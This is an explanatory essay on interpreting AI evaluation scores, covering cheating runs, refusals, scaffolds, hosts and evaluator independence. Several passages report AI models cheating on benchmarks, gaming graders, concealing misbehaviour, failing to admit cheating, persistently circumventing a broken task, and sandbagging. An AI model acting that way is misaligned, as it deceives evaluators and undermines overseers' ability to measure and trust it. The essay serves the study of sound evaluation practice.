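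An evaluator can estimate q by closing the loophole and running the items again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such a rerun on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved detection method flagged 11 runs in which a team of agents had reached the answer in an unintended way, so Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those problems. The agents solved 8 of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Since failing three problems lowered the score by 0.24 points, marking all 11 as incorrect would have lowered it to about 85.9%. A rerun is an imperfect substitute because it gives another try to any agent that looked for a leaked answer only after its own attempts had failed.

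Anthropic used a different ruling for a single agent on the same benchmark. It marked three newly flagged solutions as incorrect without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so that score and the scores for the other configurations used different detection methods. The change was small, but the same inconsistency could matter a great deal for a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

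### Whether an unforeseen shortcut shows capability

The argument for counting success by an unexpected route is most convincing when that route takes more skill than the intended one. This can happen in cybersecurity, where the test is often meant to measure skill at finding overlooked ways in, and a real attacker wouldn't follow an evaluator's rules.

A shortcut usually demonstrates a different capability from the one the score is meant to measure. This is a particular problem for time horizons. If an expert needs 16 hours to do a task properly but could copy a leaked answer in ten minutes, an agent that copies the answer has done ten minutes' work. Scoring the run as a success credits the agent with 16 hours' work. So METR's figure of 270 hours is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can do projects that take an expert seven weeks.

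Counting the run as a failure can also mislead readers into thinking the agent couldn't do the task. The BrowseComp reruns show that an agent may take a shortcut on problems it can solve. The standard rule is best for claims about dependable work, since a customer who sets limits wants an agent that keeps to them. For a claim about the most an agent can do, 50% is only a lower bound, which isn't enough on its own for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

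The cheating rate is also a finding, however the cheating runs are scored. METR lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour among GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable tendencies. It was partly reassured that these tendencies were so overt, because this suggests OpenAI would also detect more serious misalignment. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer of them, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

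### What counts as cheating

A ruling on cheating needs a definition, and official evaluators use different ones. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US centre CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task works, in a way that undermines the measurement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly disallow. If an agent looks up an answer online and the instructions don't mention web searches, CAISI would call this cheating because the score no longer measures the intended skill. Under AISI's definition, someone would first have to decide whether searching was within the task's scope.

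Hamin and Edelman distinguish *solution contamination*, in which the model gets access to information that improperly reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which the model satisfies the automated scoring without doing what the task intended. An evaluator can deal with contamination by rerunning the task without the leak. After grader gaming, the evaluator also has to repair the grader, or the model may game it again.

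CAISI searched its past logs and found that agents had passed by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, and about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified. They did so in at least 4.8% of runs on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. The rates on the first two benchmarks would barely change most rankings. CAISI's results don't contradict METR's, because CAISI searched its past logs in general, whereas METR tested one model that cheated unusually often.

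AISI's cheating rates aren't comparable with CAISI's, because AISI counts all attempts to cheat, including those that fail. This difference also affects scores. An agent may try to cheat, gain nothing from it and then solve the task honestly. That run scores 0 if the rule is to fail any run with an attempt to cheat, but 1 if the rule is to fail only runs that passed by cheating.

The agent's own account is a poor basis for a ruling. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and use a judge model to find further cases. (The judge's labels need the same checks against human ones as in any other log analysis.)

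One of AISI's cases needed two rulings, one on the model's capability and one on its behaviour. AISI had misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. The impossible task shouldn't count towards a capability score, but dropping the run altogether would discard some of the evaluation's most important evidence about how the model behaves.

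### Refusals and substitute answers

Evaluators usually score a refusal as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues list this as one way a score can understate ability. They distinguish hard refusals, in which the model openly declines, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. Soft refusals are easy to mistake for ordinary failures, so an evaluator who counts only hard refusals will miss some.

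Some models add a further complication. Anthropic screens requests to its Claude Fable models for sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator can have an older Claude model answer a blocked request as a *fallback*, or leave the refusal as it is. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from a company that runs benchmarks independently, gives scores with the fallback answers and with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. It also states how many tasks were affected, so readers can work out the score on the remaining tasks:

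| Benchmark | Tasks with a fallback | Fallback answers accepted | Counted as failures | Other tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, the published scores of 22.90% and 10.69% correspond to 60 and 28 passes. The 28 passes came from the 67 tasks without a fallback, a pass rate of 41.8%. The 22.90% applies to companies that will use Fable 5.1 with the fallback on, and the 10.69% to those that will use it with the fallback off. The 41.8% comes closest to measuring what the model can do when it answers, but the filters selected those 67 tasks by subject, not at random, and they may be easier than the rest.

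An average over many benchmarks can hide the effect of counting refusals as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators handled the earlier Claude Fable 5. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank there from 2nd to 94th. Artificial Analysis, another independent evaluator, accepted the fallback answers on roughly 8% of tasks. It ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with a blended score of 64.9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported both a composite pass rate of 22.0% and a rate of 22.8% for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone.

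How often a model refuses also depends on the harness. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on SpatialBench-Verified with a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time with Claude Code. If refusals count as failures, the highest possible score is 50.7% with Pi and 83.2% with Claude Code. Using the same harness for every model doesn't correct for this, because Claude Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi on most of the benchmarks.

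### Crashes, limits and missing items

If a run crashes because the evaluator's server lost power, the obvious ruling is to rerun the item, since the agent didn't cause the crash. If the machine ran out of memory because the agent started too many processes, scoring the run as a failure is fairer. The log has to record enough to identify the cause of the crash. An evaluator who reruns every crashed item gives extra attempts to the agents that crash most.

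Some items won't run at all, such as the 23 SWE-bench Verified items that OpenAI left out for o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* quotes its reason as "infrastructure challenges". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI also used 477 of the 500 items for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI excludes 16, typically because their tests need network access or their software versions conflict.

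A reader can calculate the largest effect such an exclusion could have. Suppose a model passes 334 of 477 items, or 70.0%. If it would have failed all 23 missing items, its score on the full benchmark would be 334/500 = 66.8%. If it would have passed them all, the score would be 357/500 = 71.4%. The true effect is probably much smaller, but a one- or two-point lead by a rival scored on all 500 items wouldn't be secure. Excluding items is easier to defend when the evaluator does it before any model runs and for a reason unrelated to the model's answers.

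Time, step and token limits produce failures that are just as ambiguous. If Model M reaches its 50-step limit halfway through a good repair, 0 is the right score for whether it can finish in 50 steps, but weak evidence about what it could do in 200. Kirgis and colleagues make the same distinction for a cybersecurity test, where a small token budget undermines a claim about an agent's general ability but only limits how far a result about one particular configuration applies elsewhere. They cite evidence that cybersecurity agents keep improving as their token budget grows by orders of magnitude. A safety evaluator should therefore report how many runs hit a limit, and not treat those runs as proof that the agent lacks the skill.

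### Suspected deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. The grader correctly marks the answer wrong, but the answer is poor evidence of what the model can do. Evidence of intent is often limited, because a model may not write out its plan as openly as o3 did on the physics questions. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging". That is a weaker claim than that none occurred, and how much weaker depends on how well the monitoring can detect sandbagging.

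Rulings on sandbagging matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score makes a model look safe. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 items, its reasoning suggests that it failed another 10 on purpose, and the developer has promised extra precautions at 45%. The model scores 40% if those 10 runs count as failures, about 44% (40/90) if they are left out, and 50% if they count as successes. Because the last score is above the threshold, the developer can't claim on this evidence that the model is below it, and should either repeat the test in a way that gives the model less reason to hold back or take the precautions.

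### Fixing the rules before the run

An evaluator who chooses the ruling after seeing the scores can often choose the winner without falsifying anything. In the earlier example, the agent passed 50 of its 100 runs cleanly and 20 by cheating. A rival with 58 clean passes, 42 failures and no cheating beats it by 58% to 50% if cheating counts as failure. The rival loses by 62.5% to 58% if the evaluator drops the cheating runs, and by 70% to 58% if they count as successes.

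The objection to fixing every rule in advance is that evaluators can't list shortcuts they haven't foreseen. An evaluator who kept strictly to an old rule might also have to publish a score they knew was misleading. Anthropic improved its cheating detection after publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6, and readers were better off with the corrected scores.

An evaluator can meet both concerns by deciding before the run that cheating and refusals count as failures, that a crash caused by the evaluator's equipment leads to one rerun, and that a named person will rule on anything else. That person should see the transcript but, where possible, not the model's name or how the ruling would affect its score. Any new ruling should apply to every model in the comparison, including those tested earlier.

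The agent needs to be told the rules too. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators close loopholes, state clear rules in the task prompts, and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If one evaluator forbids web searches and another doesn't mention them, they may report different cheating rates for the same model even if they rule on its runs in the same way.

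A rule fixed in advance doesn't guarantee an informative score. METR already had a standard rule and could have published only the 11.3-hour figure. Anyone relying on that figure would not have known how heavily it depended on the treatment of cheating.

### What to publish with the score

A report should state the rule for each kind of irregular run, whether the evaluator chose it before or after seeing the results, who applied it, how many runs it affected, and what the score would be under the alternatives. With the number of affected runs, readers can calculate the score under rulings the evaluator didn't consider, as with the 41.8% on SRE Bench. METR's post gives the horizon under all three rulings but not the number of cheating runs, so readers can't make a similar calculation.

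For the agent with 100 runs, all this fits in a short note: "50% (50 of 100 runs). Two of our staff judged that 20 other passing runs involved cheating, and we counted these as failures under a rule written before testing. The score is 62.5% if those runs are excluded and 70% if they count as passes."

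## Which system a score belongs to

A note that explains every ruling on an agent's 100 runs may still not identify the agent. The *system under test* is everything that produced the outputs: the model version, its scaffold and tools, its budget of steps, tokens and time, the provider that hosted it, and any safeguards in force. Changing any of these makes a different system, which may get a different score on the same items. The developer and the buyer of Model M tested different systems, one with 50 steps and one with 30, on different platforms. Writing "Model M scored 62%" attributes the whole system's score to the model alone.

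### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on one benchmark on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives Astra 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. (Both do part of a scaffold's job, because they determine what the model can remember from one move to the next.)

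With the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

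Astra's two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort. The 62.7% is from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from the "high" setting. ARC Prize published all the combinations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
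| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The adapter therefore adds between 36 and 81 points, depending on the effort setting. Changing the effort setting moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but only three with the adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. The foundation will publish results from both, clearly labelled. It calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

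OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its results table lists Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world use and doesn't specifically target the benchmark.

Astra did score 99.9% with those settings, but the table compares scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without saying so. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is a 55-point lead, so most of the 92-point gap in OpenAI's comparison remains without the adapter. Someone would have to run Sol with the adapter on the same games to find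 out how much of the other 37 points Astra would keep.

The claim that Astra has reached human parity also depends on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, but it measured this with the adapter. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code, and it built search programs and maze solvers. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

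### The host and the budget

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but scaffolds also affect scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, which is more than many of the gaps between rival models.

The host can affect a score even more. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, on GPQA-Diamond through 15 routes. According to The Decoder, the model scored about 80% through the hosts Together and Fireworks but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

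GLM-4.6 may have reasoned just as well on the weaker hosts. Epoch AI found that some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. It retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed, though it normally makes sure no errors remain in its own published results. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly but the host returns only half its answers, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Customers of that host would experience the same failures, but the failures are poor evidence about GLM-4.6 itself.

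Even the route to a host can affect a score. Fireworks was among the best hosts when Epoch AI sent it requests directly, but it returned errors and truncated answers through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The interface can also affect a score. Epoch AI cites a report from MiniMax, another developer, that τ-bench scores differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one.

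A tight limit on turns can make a system look weaker than it is. OpenAI reports that, on a set of recent software vulnerabilities, Astra turned 39.0% into working attacks and Sol 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's figure to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, because Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. With the higher figure for Sol, Astra's success rate is about 3.4 times Sol's instead of about seven times.

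### Why credit can't always be divided

On CORE-Bench Hard, there is no single answer to how many points of a score come from the model and how many from the scaffold. The leaderboard has results for two Claude models, each tested with both the benchmark team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code. The benchmark has 45 tasks, and each result comes from one run.

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Effect of changing the scaffold |
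|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% (23 tasks) | 42.2% (19 tasks) | −8.9 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% (19 tasks) | 77.8% (35 tasks) | +35.6 points |
| Effect of changing the model | −8.9 points | +35.6 points | |

If a team switches from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, it solves 12 more tasks. Whether it changes the model or the scaffold first, it loses four tasks with the first change and gains 16 with the second. The whole improvement therefore seems to come from Claude Code if the team changes the model first, and from Opus 4.5 if it changes the scaffold first.

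The total can be written as:

35 = 23 − 4 (new model alone) − 4 (new scaffold alone) + 20 (the two together)

The last 20 tasks come from combining the model and scaffold changes. An analyst could average the results from the two orders of making the changes and credit the model and the scaffold with six tasks each, but that is only a rule for sharing credit. Neither change produced a gain of six tasks in any run.

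With so few tasks, Opus 4.1's loss of four could easily be luck. The interaction of 20 tasks, or 44 points, is harder to attribute to chance. Treating the four results as independent samples gives a standard error of about 14 points for the interaction, so the estimate is roughly three standard errors from zero.

Kapoor, whose team runs the leaderboard, offers two explanations in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. The older Sonnet 4 also improved with Claude Code, from 33% to 47%, so tuning the 4.5 models can't be the only explanation.

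The size of the effect also depends on the tasks. Kapoor's team later repaired the benchmark, removing faulty tasks and tasks that agents could solve by reading an answer already in the files. On the repaired version, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.1% for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a gain of only three tasks out of 39. The comparison is confounded because the Claude Code runs used extended reasoning and had 45 minutes per task, while the CORE-Agent runs had five hours per task and did not use extended reasoning.

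Systems with equal scores can also differ in which tasks they solve. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with another scaffold, OpenCode, but each combination solved six tasks that the other failed. Opus 4.5 could solve each task with at least one of the three scaffolds.

The logs show some of the reasons. Opus 4.5 read its answer from an image of a chart in 62% of runs with CORE-Agent and 3% with Claude Code. Claude Code usually led it to the numbers in the program's output instead. Across the models, reading a chart worked well when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

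Evaluators need to record the scaffold's version as well as the model's, because the scaffold's name alone may not be specific enough. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with version 0.122 of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, than with version 0.130.0. With the later version, the model issued about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In these cases a reader can at least find out which system was tested. Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025 showed what happens when the name on a score covers more than one model. Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The model behind that score was an experimental version adapted for chat, not the Maverick that Meta released for download. (Meta had also tried other variants on the site in private, which raises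 a separate problem of selection.)

Outside testers then ran the released models, and many got results that didn't match Meta's, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained the models on test sets. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that he attributed the mismatches to differences between cloud services.

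In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the Financial Times a different account. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that he said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and openly criticized how Meta ran its AI work, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But he was a senior insider, and the experimental entry on LMArena fits what he described. His remarks quoted in the press don't establish which version produced each of the other scores.

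Al-Dahle's explanation was plausible but incomplete. Epoch AI's later results for GLM-4.6 show that the choice of host alone can change a score by 40 points. But the chat-tuned model and the released one were different models, whichever host ran them. LeCun's account is consistent with Al-Dahle's denial of training on test sets, because a team can choose the best version for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions.

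Suppose version A of a model scores 80% on coding and 60% on chat, while version B scores 60% on coding and 80% on chat. If the developer publishes the best score for each test under one name, it reports 80% on both. Each figure is accurate, but the report is misleading because no one can download a model that scores 80% on both tests.

Different systems can share a column in a results table without deception if the developer discloses it. In OpenAI's launch table for Astra, some figures listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable models come from Mythos, which the footnotes describe as Fable with fewer safeguards. Fable 5.1's score on a medical test includes answers from Opus 5 where Fable refused. Astra ran one coding test with an added instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files. The footnotes let readers account for these differences, but that information is lost when someone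 copies only the table.

### Safeguards on and off

Safety evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do if someone got around them. This is sensible, but the score belongs to a different system from the one on sale. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software faults into working attacks, and reports a score of 100%. The Astra that customers received at launch refuses to write even a demonstration attack. The 100% is relevant to anyone worried about stolen model files or a successful jailbreak, but a security company can't use it to judge what its subscription will let it do.

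Safeguards can also change a comparison between models. OpenAI gave its models computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and measured how often the outcome was bad. It then repeated the test with Auto-review, an automatic check on the agent's actions.

| | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Sol's rate is about nine times Astra's without Auto-review and about 2.4 times Astra's with it. A researcher studying how well OpenAI trained the two models would want the figures without Auto-review, whereas a company that always keeps it on should compare the figures with it, 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. Because OpenAI chose the tasks to elicit misbehaviour, none of the four figures estimates how often misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use.

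### The product as sold or a common set-up

One view is that evaluators should score only what people can use. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings developers use in their products, because a harness that discards a model's reasoning tests the model under conditions customers may never encounter. A buyer who wants to know whether Claude Code can repair their software gets indirect evidence at best from a score for the same model in a different scaffold.

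The opposing view is that comparisons need a common set-up. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit organisation, tests every model with the same simple scaffold, which provides only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives fair comparison as the reason. If each model has a different scaffold, a higher score may reflect a better scaffold rather than a better model. Epoch AI adds that customising the set-up for each model risks tuning the set-up to the test. Outsiders can also rerun a common scaffold more easily than a company's product, which the company can update at any time.

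But a common scaffold doesn't isolate the model, because it may suit one model better than another. On the repaired CORE-Bench, the choice of scaffold decides which of two leading models looks better:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 92.3% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent and OpenCode are both common set-ups, but Opus leads by 49 points in one and trails by one task in the other. The reasoning settings also varied, so the scaffold may not account for all of the change. A common set-up measures how well each model works in that particular scaffold. Kapoor's team had assumed that models and scaffolds were loosely enough connected for one scaffold to serve every model, but came to doubt this after seeing its results for Opus 4.5.

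The developer's own scaffold isn't always the strongest. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent beat Claude Code, although CORE-Agent had more time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex appeared to outperform METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do should therefore try several scaffolds, not just the developer's.

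Publishing both kinds of score, as ARC Prize now does, is best when the evaluator has the resources. Otherwise, the choice should depend on the decision the score is meant to inform. A company buying a finished agent needs a test of that agent with its safeguards on, run through the host the company will use. A company that plans to build its own scaffold learns more from a common set-up, particularly one close to its own. If the buyer of Model M will run it for 30 steps on its own platform, the 49% score is more useful than the developer's 62%, even if the 62% is entirely correct.

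## Who stands behind a result

Even if the buyer knows which system produced the developer's 62%, it may not know who is responsible for the figure. A published result involves at least six jobs, which one company may do alone or several organisations may share.

| Role | Job in producing the 62% | What the person can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Pays for the tasks or the run | The amount, the conditions and what the funder got in return |
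| Item author | Writes the 100 tasks and their hidden tests | That each task has a solution and the tests match the description |
| Operator | Runs the harness | Which system ran, with what settings, and how many times |
| Person in charge of grading | Chooses and applies the tests or the judge model | That the grading followed the rule, and how often the rule errs |
| Analyst | Makes rulings, calculates the 62% and draws conclusions | The arithmetic, and the reasons for each ruling and inference |
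| Publisher | Announces the result | That the announcement matches the analysis |

People can honestly vouch only for work that they did or checked. Suppose the developer pays an outside firm to run the 100 tasks, and Model M passes 62. The developer then announces that "an independent test shows that Model M repairs 62% of real software faults." The firm can vouch for the 62 passes. It didn't write the tasks or claim that they resemble real faults, so only the developer stands behind the claim about real faults. Calling the whole result "independent" wrongly suggests that the firm backs that claim too.

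A developer can also run the tests while an outsider reviews the argument. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on the company's own evaluations, monitoring and staff survey, much of which it didn't publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses whether the evidence supports the report's claims, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished evidence out. METR can vouch for its assessment of the argument, but Anthropic remains responsible for the underlying figures.

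A testing programme can separate some of these roles from the start. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes one called AITE, which NIST launched in July 2026. Researchers contribute test data, developers submit models without seeing the data, and NIST runs the tests. NIST warns that publishing a result doesn't mean the government endorses the product.

### What the Evaluation Cards audit found

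Most public results have only one source. For the Evaluation Cards audit of June 2026, Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 results contributed by 30 organisations. They used software to match different names for the same model or benchmark, then grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric and compared different organisations' scores. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

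In 181 groups, more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all the pairs that several organisations had reported on, only 7.2% showed such a difference, presumably because many of those pairs had no two results on the same metric.

The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. Suppose two organisations each run Model M once on the same 100 items, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 24 items and always gets the same result on the other 76. The two scores will differ by more than five points about 11% of the time, even if the set-ups are identical. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences, but the 51.9% isn't an error rate, because both scores in a group may be correct for systems with different hosts or scaffolds. The matching software may also have merged two versions of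 a model that shared a name.

Most single-source results apparently came from outsiders rather than developers. Results that came only from developers made up 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Nobody else had checked the single-source results, whether they came from outsiders or developers.

Developers and outsiders both often left out the basic details needed to repeat a test, and 96.5% of the audited combinations lacked at least one. Developers disclosed less than outsiders. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both had reported results, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers' contained none.

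A developer may have put its settings in a footnote that nobody copied into the database, and some models don't let users set a temperature. But 16.6% is also a poor rate, so a reader can't assume that a third-party result includes enough information to repeat it.

It is easier to establish who reported a result. EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* explains that results appear as verified, with a checkmark, if an organisation submits them through its own account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The checkmark confirms who submitted the score, but the organisation still has to show that the score is right.

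### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In the FrontierMath dispute, readers didn't know that the company reporting a record score had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 with new, unpublished problems, and its paper didn't mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch AI updated the paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

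In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that many of the people who worked on the benchmark hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. He said Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the launch of o3, and accepted that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

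OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no public evidence shows that it trained on them. But a company that has the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, for example by choosing the scaffold or model version that does best. Epoch AI could vouch for the problems because it had written them, but OpenAI had run the test. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

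When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, roughly 15 points below OpenAI's own result. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. Epoch AI used 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. If those were two independent samples of similar problems, the gap would be about four standard errors, so luck in the choice of problems is a poor explanation. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI staff said they had optimised the release for speed and everyday use.

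Both figures could therefore be correct. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's 10%, but the 25% became the headline. The dispute over funding made the gap look more suspicious than a change of model and settings alone would have.

Epoch AI afterwards disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other 250, that would suggest access to the solutions had helped.

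This check can detect only a large effect. At a score of about 25%, the standard error of the difference between 50 held-out problems and 250 shared ones is about 6.7 points, so an advantage of less than about 13 points could easily be luck. The check also can't detect an advantage from seeing only the questions, because OpenAI receives the questions in both groups.

### Standards for outside evaluators

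The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has since produced an independence standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to develop it, has published an account of how it follows the standard:

- **Access:** it asks for a version of the model close to the one on release and a version without safeguards, and states publicly if its access was insufficient.
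- **Money:** it may accept payment to cover its costs, but never payment that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding.
- **Analysis:** it chooses the methods and controls the interpretation and wording of its public reports.
- **Redaction:** developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't use redactions to hide poor performance, and it indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

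Under these rules, OpenAI could still have funded FrontierMath, but an evaluator using the benchmark would have had to disclose its own financial ties to OpenAI. METR goes further than disclosure, as its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, though they give it access to models and free use of them. METR still depends on the companies, because it can't evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's permission. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as a "lopsided power dynamic".

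### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

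Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. By 5 November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before October, so the reviews don't by themselves show what the new access has added.

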